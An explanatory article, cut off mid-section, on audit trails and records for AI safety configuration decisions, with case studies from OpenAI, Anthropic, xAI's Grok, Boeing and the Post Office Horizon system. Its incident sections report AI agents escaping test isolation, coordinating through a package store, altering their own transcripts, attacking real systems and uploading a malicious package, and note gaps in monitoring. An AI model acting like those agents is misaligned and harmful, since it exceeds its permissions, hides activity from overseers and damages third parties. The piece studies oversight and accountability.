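# Record keeping and audit trails for AI safety configuration decisions

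## What is a safety configuration decision, and what records does it leave?

An AI system's safety configuration is the group of settings that control its safeguards and that people can change without retraining the system. These settings control what the system's standing instructions forbid, how readily a filter blocks a message, which programs and websites the system can reach, and whether an alarm goes off when the system misbehaves. A safety configuration decision is a choice to set, loosen, tighten, waive or switch off one of these settings, or to leave it unchanged after a warning.

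Most such decisions are routine and many are sensible, but after an accident somebody has to work out which configuration was in force at the time and how it came to be set. That depends on an audit trail, a time-ordered set of records from which a later reader can recover past events. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, argue that when harm occurs, organisations often cannot establish which version was live, who approved its release or why someone changed it.

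### The settings around a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, consists of a very large set of numbers (its parameters) and the architecture that arranges them. People always use it with other components around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents for definitions. It proposes calling the parameters and architecture the "model", and the model plus everything around it, including the interface for inputs and outputs, the "system". This distinction can determine who is held responsible. In a Chinese case the paper cites, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the developers rather than the underlying model because components of their system had elicited the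 obscene output.

The best-known of these components is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that applies to every conversation. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) give the example of a prompt with the line "avoid generating content involving real public figures". If a pupil then asks for a homework essay about Taylor Swift, a model that ranks the system prompt above the user's request should refuse. Operators can rewrite such a line quickly, and often do so as an ad hoc fix.

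A content filter is a program, separate from the model, that rates incoming or outgoing messages for harm. OpenAI's moderation service, for instance, can return scores along with the generated text, and an operator can choose the threshold above which it acts. The scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more confidence that the text breaks the rules. *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, a page on Microsoft's site, cautions against reading them as probabilities, so a score of 0.70 does not mean a 70 per cent chance of harm.

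Other vendors use words instead of numbers, and the same words mean different things at different vendors. Microsoft's Azure service grades content as safe, low, medium or high in severity and by default filters medium and above, so moving the threshold to high lets more through. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has customers choose a filter strength instead, and a higher strength catches more, according to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter*. A note that someone "moved the self-harm filter from medium to high" would therefore mean a looser filter on Azure and a stricter one on AWS.

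Permissions determine what the system can access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a research environment for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The company intended some agents to have no internet or tool access, while others needed a limited browser or the ability to install software packages. Monitoring settings determine whether a program checks for problems and whom it alerts. For example, a security tool might notify staff that an agent has started probing the network. Account limits apply safeguards based on who the user is, so a chatbot operator might block romantic role-play for users under 18.

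Written behaviour rules are a borderline case. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets out how the company wants its models to behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict. When a provider, the company that develops a model, uses such rules in training, their effect becomes part of the model's parameters, and operators can't simply switch it off. But someone still chose the wording, and changing it can alter the safeguards in every product that uses the model.

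There is decent evidence that the setup around a model matters a good deal for safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests the same six models directly and through three scaffolds, the software that wraps a model and manages its work. It also reviews an earlier study of 750 tasks for embodied agents, which found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. The evidence on system prompts is messier. Neumann and colleagues sorted the claims in 287 papers and found that they conflict. In some studies, stating values explicitly in the prompt makes unsafe outputs rarer, while in others models remain unsafe despite explicit directives. A saved copy of a prompt is therefore good evidence of what the operator wanted but weaker evidence of what the system did.

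The configuration is usually split between companies. The provider sets baseline rules, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own work or product, adds instructions and picks thresholds. As Neumann and colleagues point out, neither can fully see the other's constraints. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering?*, described how this can affect a deployer. An Azure filter was blocking one of his prompts for suspected self-harm about 60 per cent of the time, apparently because the prompt contained an incident report that mentioned injuries. A few weeks later the identical text went through every time, although he had not changed the prompt, the model or the filter settings. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft updates its classifiers from time to time and publishes no changelog for them. Even a complete record of Donoher's own settings would have shown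 no changes during this period.

### A threshold goes from 0.50 to 0.70

In an invented case, a company runs a chatbot on another firm's model. A filter gives every user message a self-harm score from 0 to 1, and at 0.50 or above the chatbot replaces its normal reply with the details of a crisis line. Staff find that the filter often flags song lyrics, crime novels and nursing coursework. Someone raises the threshold to 0.70, the false alarms subside, and staff move on to other work. Weeks later, a user comes to harm after a long conversation with the chatbot.

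The frustration behind the change is real. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user described an image that failed moderation for violence at a score of about 0.35. The user wanted to allow harmless pictures that happened to include a weapon or a skull.

Whether the new threshold contributed to the harm depends on how the filter scored the user's most alarming message. If the score was 0.62, the old threshold would have caught the message and the new one did not. If it was 0.30, neither threshold would have caught it. If it was 0.85, the message should have triggered the filter under either threshold, which would point to a fault somewhere else.

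### Activity log, change record, decision record

To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator first needs to know what the system did. The activity log automatically records inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors. Here it might contain the message, its score of 0.62 and an ordinary reply, which on their own would suggest that the filter worked as intended. The investigator also needs a change record, which gives a setting's old and new values, the time of the change, and the person or program that made it. Only this record would show that the same message would have brought up the crisis line a month earlier.

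The company needs a separate decision record to show why it thought 0.70 was safe. This record should include who approved the change, on what evidence, for what reason and under what conditions. The activity log and the change record would be identical whether a manager relied on a count of false alarms and a test of what the filter would now miss, or an engineer just picked a round number.

Ojewale and colleagues build this difference into their proposed design. Software automatically records when a filter triggers or a live configuration changes, while people write the entries for approvals and waivers, each with an owner, a rationale and a scope. A waiver is a recorded permission to depart from a normal safeguard, ideally limited in scope and time. OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking ability show why waivers are needed. The company ran the tests without the filters it uses in its public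 products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. That reason is defensible, and a waiver would limit the exception to particular tests and set an end date.

Many organisations have the material for a decision record, but it is scattered. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose mortgage chatbot gives a customer unsuitable advice. The bank's reviewers need the prompt templates in use at the time, the approvals, any emergency fixes, and the names of those who authorised the fixes. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many current deployments this information is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

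### What one cloud service logs

Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service for running AI models from various developers, keeps the activity log separate from the change record. The change record comes from CloudTrail, a general AWS logging service. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, CloudTrail records who made a request, when and from which internet address, and it logs configuration requests by default. It also logs most ordinary calls to a model, but the only request detail in AWS's sample entry is the model's name. The entry contains neither the prompt nor the output.

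The conversation itself goes into a separate log, if it is recorded at all. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a feature that collects full requests and responses. The feature is off by default and covers only calls through one of Bedrock's access points. CloudTrail can record filter results, such as that a guardrail (AWS's term for a configurable bundle of filters) blocked a message for violence with high confidence, but only if the customer has separately turned on logging for events of that type. These logging settings are themselves safety settings. An operator that leaves them at their defaults may be able to prove when a threshold changed but have no record of what its chatbot told the user.

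Neither log has a place for the reason. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists the fields of an entry, including the time, the requester's identity, the parameters of the request and any error. An entry has no field for a justification or an approver. The one field named "reason" explains why an entry arrived late or incomplete. The identity is that of the account that sent the request, so if a deployment program pushed the new threshold, the entry identifies the program.

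A request to change a filter through AWS's *UpdateGuardrail* contains the new strengths and thresholds, and an optional description of the guardrail in up to 200 characters. An engineer could fit a justification into the description, but the request doesn't require one. It also omits the old value, so an investigator has to look up the previous request. AWS tells customers who want an ongoing record past 90 days to set one up themselves. If a company chose its filter settings at launch and loosened them a year later, the entry with the original value may no longer exist.

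AWS can see that a request arrived but not the meeting where somebody agreed to it, so it would be unfair to call this gap in CloudTrail's records a defect. A vendor learns more when it takes part in the decision. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* explains that in early 2025 any Azure customer could move a severity threshold, but turning a filter partly or fully off required Microsoft's approval, for which eligible customers applied by form. Switching a filter off would thus leave an application with Microsoft. The invented chatbot operator only moved a threshold, so it did not need Microsoft's approval.

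### Who reads the records

A regulator investigating the chatbot company would ask whether it met its legal duties, which vary by country and product. The regulator would want to know whether anyone weighed the risk before the threshold went up, and whether that person had the authority to approve the increase. The regulator will find most of the answer by checking the decision record, and a missing record is also evidence.

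An auditor checks whether an organisation follows the controls it has set or accepted, and is less interested in this one threshold than in whether changes of this kind generally go through approval. One way to find out is to sample change records and look for the decision record that matches each. A move from 0.50 to 0.70 without approval is a finding even if no user was harmed, and so is an approval dated after the change.

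The incident investigator works backwards from the harm to find out which threshold was in force during the conversation, whether the filter scored the message at all, and whether a threshold of 0.50 would have made a difference. This requires all the records, timestamped against a common clock. Even then, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, an audit trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another. The investigator can show that the old setting would have brought up the crisis line, but needs other evidence to determine whether the user would have called it.

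### When the decision is to carry on

A change record doesn't include decisions to leave things as they are, which can matter as much as any change. In July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool detected a sweep of the internal network on 27 June, two weeks before the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Responders traced the sweep to agents that were using a software-package store to exchange messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI writes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

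The advice to let the run continue changed no setting, so even a complete change record would not include it. The staff may have had good reasons given what they knew, and an investigator would want to know those reasons above all. It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI uses the word "advised" for what staff did, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) uses "determined". "Advised" suggests that someone else had the final say, and a decision record would name that person.

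Ojewale and colleagues say an organisation should log when a concern was discovered, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted and what they decided. Their example decisions are all actions, such as a rollback or a temporary suspension, but the same fields would also work for a decision to continue unchanged.

Leaving a setting unchanged counts as a safety configuration decision only when someone has warned about it. Recording every unchanged setting would be absurd, since nearly all settings are unchanged at any given moment. Suppose a moderator at the chatbot company had reported several worrying conversations with scores between 0.50 and 0.70, and a manager had kept the threshold where it was. The manager would have made a second safety configuration decision. Without a note of it, the company's change record would be the same as if the moderator had reported nothing.

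## What records did investigators of recent AI incidents have, and what did they lack?

Outsiders know only in outline about several staff choices in the Hugging Face incident, including OpenAI's decision to let its June test continue. The public record of the agents' steps is much more detailed, in places down to the minute. The records of Anthropic's incidents in the same year, and of two 2025 episodes involving xAI's chatbot Grok, have other kinds of gaps.

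### Which safeguards were off at OpenAI

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had deliberately left out the filters used in its public products. It said the agents also lacked the system prompts it gives to deployed models and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they run.

In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI staff added the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, the company's coding product. This could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These are the company's early figures about its own products, and safeguards may look more effective in a laboratory rerun than they are in real use. Still, the effect is so large that investigators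 would struggle to explain why a run went wrong without knowing which of these layers were on.

Internet access is harder to establish because it varied from one workload to the next. An agent in a training run on 8 May had none. Five days later, an agent in another training experiment could reach the internet through a centrally controlled cache, and used it to search Hugging Face's website. Investigators therefore need to check internet access for each run separately. Many research workloads also shared one login for the software-package store, which makes it harder to work out from the store's own log which agent did what.

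Monitoring coverage was also a configuration decision. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it used them mainly on internal coding work and not on research runs. The company estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It does not say who decided what the earlier monitoring covered, or whether anyone had proposed extending it.

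### What staff knew, and when

Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, along with some disallowed internet access. OpenAI reports this in one sentence and doesn't say what happened next. The team may have filed a report that nobody read, judged the behaviour harmless, or told a manager who decided to carry on. Each of these failures would need a different remedy.

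The alert of 27 June came a month later, and the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. Whether that advice was reasonable depends on what they had looked at. On the evening of 26 June, agents had gained administrator rights over the package store and created two administrator accounts there. OpenAI describes finding evidence of that compromise only on 5 July. The on-call staff may have checked the store's user list on 27 June and missed the new accounts, which would be a problem with detection, or they may never have opened the list, which would be a problem with the company's procedure. A decision record that listed the evidence consulted would show which happened.

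Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the package store offline, and responders investigating the outage the next day found the compromise. They took the store down, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Preserving the storage was probably the best record keeping in the episode, because a rebuilt store replaced the old one within hours. OpenAI's published timeline of events in the old store goes back to 20 April and presumably relies at least partly on the preserved storage.

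Over the same two days the company closed the holes it knew about. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not then know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. The responders of 27 June had known about the board for more than a week. A written entry from that day might have helped the leaders learn of it, although busy people also overlook written entries.

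OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Its report covers the restart in one short sentence, which omits who approved it, any conditions attached, and what staff tested first. The timeline lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store, but not whether staff or agents made them. If staff made them, the failures may have been part of the case for restarting. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website despite the repairs.

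That timeline covers what OpenAI calls key technical events and gives the times of most of them to the minute. It includes some staff actions, such as rebuilding the store and, on 19 July, starting to shut down the runs about five and a half hours after an alert. It omits the May observation, the June advice and the July restart, although at each of those points somebody could have stopped the tests, or kept them stopped, before the attack on Hugging Face began. A table of technical events doesn't have to list decisions, and OpenAI writes that it is separately reviewing its handling of such incidents.

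One of OpenAI's changes should leave better evidence in future incidents. When monitors page the safety, security and research teams, those teams are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A decision to continue should therefore rest on a specific finding that one person can write down and another can check. The company also intends to specify who may pause a run and who may approve restarting it.

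OpenAI used both its own logs and information from Hugging Face to connect its tests with the break-in, which would have taken longer with either company's records alone. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 20 July, after a fresh alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had also found the outside account and the address of OpenAI's package store.

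### What the outside investigators saw

OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of those agents had gone on to take part in the attack. The investigators had a rich activity log of about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

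The investigators received the evidence in stages, and their understanding changed with each one. The original plan was to spend two days on site. They started with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by the end of the first visit, all picked by OpenAI staff who had searched for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators drew a random sample of messages and could match only a few of those about the attack to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts using a much simpler rule, a text search for ExploitGym runs from the period that had interacted with the main message board.

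With the fuller set, the investigators could trace who had written and read which message. They also found that agents had altered parts of some transcripts. If the engagement had ended after the planned two days, they would have missed this, and their account would have relied on records that the company under investigation had selected. METR thanks staff for sharing more when asked and does not suggest that OpenAI chose the early set to mislead, but even an honest search for suspicious terms can miss most of what happened.

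The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for single actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times, mostly from moments when an agent had checked the clock, and tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To test completeness, they drew another 100 messages at random and found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. Some transcripts broke off early, and others had lost stretches when an agent's environment reset. Allowing for these gaps, the investigators estimated that their records covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

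The investigators had almost no records from the days before that, when staff advised against stopping the run, found the compromise and prepared to restart. OpenAI had set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the package store was rebuilt and no board messages from 26 June to 6 July. OpenAI told them that the rebuild had erased the old board and that they were missing no critical steps. It had also preserved the old store's storage on 5 July, so copies of at least some of those messages may well exist.

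At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, during the attack, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators. METR thinks an unexpected outside process probably ended them, because the agents had not been discussing a time when their budgets would all run out. OpenAI's report does not explain the stop. A scheduled job, a crash or a member of staff could have caused it. Activity against Hugging Face fell away afterwards, and a change record might show whether this was due to a safeguard or luck.

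Nobody could have read all these transcripts in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes that took a while to catch, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had presented some of the evidence misleadingly. This is a reason for caution about the finer details of how the agents in the transcripts reasoned, where the investigators often had to rely on summaries they could not check by hand.

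The terms of access limited the findings as much as the data did. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered which models took part, what prompts they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. None was about staff decisions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation process, and its planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and were not tasked with confirming its contents.

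OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. In return, METR could state at the top of its report whether the redactions mattered. It wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR took no fee, but it acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions.

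Outsiders thus saw far more of what the agents did than of what OpenAI's staff decided. The investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth, but those conversations were about the agents and the datasets. OpenAI may well hold tickets, chat messages and sign-offs that would fill in the details of the May observation, the June advice and the July restart, but outsiders cannot tell whether such records exist unless the company shows them.

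California's attorney general has tried to get more records by subpoena. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

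### Anthropic's search for runs with internet access

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude reached the internet from a test and broke into the systems of real organisations. As at OpenAI, the models were deliberately run without the safeguards of the released products, but the open internet connection was a mistake.

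The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Anthropic's prompts stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access in the environments, which an outside firm called Irregular had built. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two firms and writes that neither knew of the misconfiguration until the July review. Other choices in the set-up made the problem worse: the prompts set no limits on where Claude could look, and in one exercise the fictional company shared its name with a real website.

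An investigator would ask early for a saved copy of the prompt, but here it would have been misleading because it recorded what Anthropic believed about the network. The actual setting could be found only by examining the machines themselves or what Claude managed to do with them.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had found the three incidents, the earliest from April, among 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed an intrusion, so neither could have alerted it sooner.

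The search behind the figure of 141,006 was incomplete. To move quickly, staff had relied on AI agents to find relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR's independent review, so, as at OpenAI, the evidence became more complete because outsiders were going to examine it. One of the runs in it, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, turned out to be a fourth incident. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September.

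The company then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training runs unrelated to hacking. It first screened them for traces of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

A record of each run's actual network settings would probably have shortened the investigation, though this is an inference, since Anthropic does not address the question. Much of the work went into establishing which runs could reach the internet, and staff had to deduce that from traces the models left once they were connected. With a reliable entry for every run, staff could have queried a database instead. The runs that the first search missed would most likely have turned up in July with the rest,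 and the reviewers could have concentrated on what Claude did in them.

The entry would have to come from a test of the connection, such as an attempt to load an outside page just before the run starts. A copy of the intended configuration would probably have read "no internet" for every affected run, because that is what Anthropic believed. The entry would also have to be copied from the contractor's environment to Anthropic's files. Even then, the entry would not reveal a breakout like the one at OpenAI, where agents got around the network restrictions. To find that kind of incident, someone still has to examine what happened during the run.

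Anthropic's later post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) comes close to calling for such a record. The company now asks outside testers to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to give instructions about the internet ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may turn out to be false. The post does not mention keeping the results of the verification, which would take little extra work once the check is done.

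In the same post, Anthropic acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. The transcript of the January incident therefore existed for about seven months before anyone recognised what was in it, a delay that extra logging would not have prevented.

Anthropic also corrected its first reading of the transcripts. In July it wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. It based this largely on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. It conceded that it should not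 have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

Much of the new evidence came from experiments in which staff restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the information it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In the reruns, clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

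Reruns like these require both a detailed transcript and a working copy of the model. METR could not query the main model in the OpenAI incident because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it afterwards. That was sensible containment, but it prevented METR from testing explanations by rerunning the model. An organisation that takes this step after an accident may want to preserve a safe way for investigators to run the model.

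It is unclear from Anthropic's posts about its misunderstanding with Irregular which firm thought the other was responsible for the connection, or what they had agreed in writing. It is also unclear whether the connection was open from the start or someone opened it later. Anthropic writes that it approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible, in line with the practice of "blameless" reviews, which try to learn from an accident without assigning fault. This approach probably makes people more willing to talk, but it also leaves outside readers without the details that a change record and a decision record would contain.

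METR may learn more at Anthropic than it did at OpenAI. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also gives METR access to employees, who may share confidential information, so investigators could at least ask who set up the connection and why nobody checked it.

### When internet access was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that summer, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model was again running without its usual cyber safeguards, but in this case, Anthropic notes, it had internet access by design.

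A log of network settings would have helped little there, since it would have shown the connection on, as planned. An investigator would want the decision record to learn why the test needed the live internet and who accepted an open connection together with reduced safeguards. The record should also state which actions were off limits and who was watching the run. Anthropic has since said that when a pre-release test needs internet access, it will work with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. An approval should cite the result of that assessment as evidence.

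### Grok's system prompt

The Grok episodes of 2025 occurred in a public product, and the setting at issue was the system prompt. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to users' posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to posts on unrelated topics.

xAI explained the behaviour in a statement on X on 15 May. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the day before, the company wrote, there had been an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had circumvented the existing review process for prompt edits. xAI evidently had a change record of some kind, since it could time the edit closely and knew what the new text did. It must also have known what a proper approval looked like, or it could not have called the change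 unauthorised. The statement did not give the wording of the modification, the person or role behind it, or the way that person had avoided review.

xAI had disclosed slightly more about a similar change three months earlier. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking for confirmation. Two such changes to Grok's prompt within three months suggest that staff could skip review, at least until May.

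In its May statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock monitoring team. Outsiders can verify only the publication. xAI opened a public repository of Grok prompts that month. GitHub keeps earlier versions of a file and the date of each change, so the repository is also a public record of changes.

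The repository proved useful after Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X on 8 July. Readers could see that xAI had recently added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, and that xAI removed the line after the outcry. It was natural to infer that the line had caused the posts.

xAI's own explanation, posted on 12 July, was different. The company traced the behaviour to an update in code "upstream" of the bot and separate from the language model, which had been live for 16 hours. The update had brought outdated instructions back into use, and these made Grok prone to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI wrote that it had identified the responsible lines by experiment. One of them told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

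xAI therefore kept its promise to publish, at least in form, but the published prompts did not settle what had happened. If the company's explanation is right, the decisive instructions reached the bot through code that a reader of the prompt files had little chance of seeing. The repository holds the text that xAI chose to post. To show which instructions the live bot was using on 8 July, the company would have needed to release a record from the running system, and its statement came without one. Nor did xAI say who had approved the update, or whether the stricter review it had promised in May covered the surrounding code as well as the prompt.

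## What happened in other fields when the record of a change was missing?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may still hold records that would settle the open questions about their incidents. In three cases from other fields, by contrast, outsiders now know fairly precisely which records existed, because accident investigators or courts could demand documents and question staff. Boeing workers opened a panel in an aircraft without making the required record. Fujitsu's logs for a British accounting system showed when engineers had logged on, but not what they did. In a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the two sides disagreed about whether the crash data existed.

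### The door plug on Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, a panel blew out of the side of the Boeing 737. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage that some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts meant to stop the plug from sliding upwards were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, three months before the accident.

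The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the missing bolts to a repair at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, in September 2023. Boeing had found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier, was responsible for replacing them, but Boeing staff first had to remove the bolts and open the plug. Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever anyone disturbed a part that had already passed inspection. This record cancels the earlier acceptance, lists the steps for putting the part back, and specifies who must sign for each step. Neither the NTSB nor Boeing could find a removal record for this plug.

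The missing record deprived investigators of a piece of evidence, and it also meant that nothing prompted an inspector to look at the plug after someone closed it. An inspector signed off the related work on 20 September, but she told investigators that she had checked the signatures for the rivet repair and had not looked at the aircraft. By then, sidewall panels covered the plug.

Investigators had to piece together the timeline from work messages, timecards, badge records and photographs. On the evening of 17 September, someone wrote in Boeing's message tracker that any removal would need a written record first. At 7:00 the next morning, another entry read "door is being opened by mechanic". The plug was open by mid-morning (the NTSB's report gives 10:35 in one place and 10:53 in another) and still open at 17:09 on 19 September. About an hour and a half later, staff discussing the cabin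 interior exchanged a photograph of the closed plug, with no bolts in the three visible positions.

None of this identified the people who did the work. Badge records showed that the door team's manager, a team lead and three other members were at the aircraft on the morning someone opened the plug, but none of them said they knew who had opened it. The one team member with experience of opening plugs was on leave on the days the plug was opened and closed, and nobody from the team was on duty when it was closed. Security video might have helped, but Boeing kept it for only 30 days, so the footage was gone more than two months before the accident. In June 2024 a Boeing executive told journalists that "we know the move crew", the staff who prepare aircraft to leave the factory, "closed the plug". At an NTSB hearing that August, she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed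 it.

Investigators need to know who made a change even when they aren't trying to assign blame. The NTSB writes that, without knowing who opened the plug, it could not determine whether they had enough training to understand why the removal record was important. They may never have learned the rule, or they may have tried to follow it and been confused by the instruction, which was more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than directions to make a record. The instruction had also featured in 16 regulatory compliance cases between 2018 and 2023. The NTSB recommended both clearer guidance and recurrent training, which is sensible when the evidence can't rule out either explanation.

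A search of Boeing's production system found 62 documented occasions since 2018 on which staff had opened or removed a plug, all with removal records. The search could not find undocumented openings or removals, so it doesn't show that staff always made a record.

The NTSB would have learned from a completed removal record who opened the plug and who signed for its closure. The record would also probably have prevented the accident, because it would have required an inspection while the bolts were still missing.

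The investigators lost the cockpit recording as well. The aircraft's recorder held two hours of sound and recorded over the oldest part as long as it had power. Alaska Airlines instructed pilots in its manual to pull the recorder's circuit breaker after an accident, but these pilots did not, and by the time maintenance staff pulled it, the recorder had overwritten the audio from the flight. The NTSB therefore could not establish whether anything besides noise had stopped the captain and a flight attendant from hearing each other over the intercom. By the NTSB's count, more than 20 of its investigations since October 2018 have lost evidence this way.

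The NTSB asked for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders in 2018. Congress required them in 2024, and in February 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, added the requirement for new aircraft to its rules. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) puts the extra cost at no more than about $5,209 per recorder. Airlines have until 16 May 2030 to refit existing aircraft, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. In the meantime, the agency has advised crews and maintenance teams to cut the recorder's power after a serious event (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*), which still depends on someone remembering to do it.

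### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 2000, the British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon, run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who managed local branches under contract, had to account for any difference between the cash in the till and the amount Horizon showed. They had to make up shortfalls of less than £150 immediately but could ask for time to pay larger ones. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and a branch could not trade in the next accounting period until its sub-postmaster had completed the statement for the last one.

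The Post Office treated many shortfalls as theft or fraud. About 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office acknowledged a mindset that Horizon had no bugs and that any problems came from users' mistakes or dishonesty.

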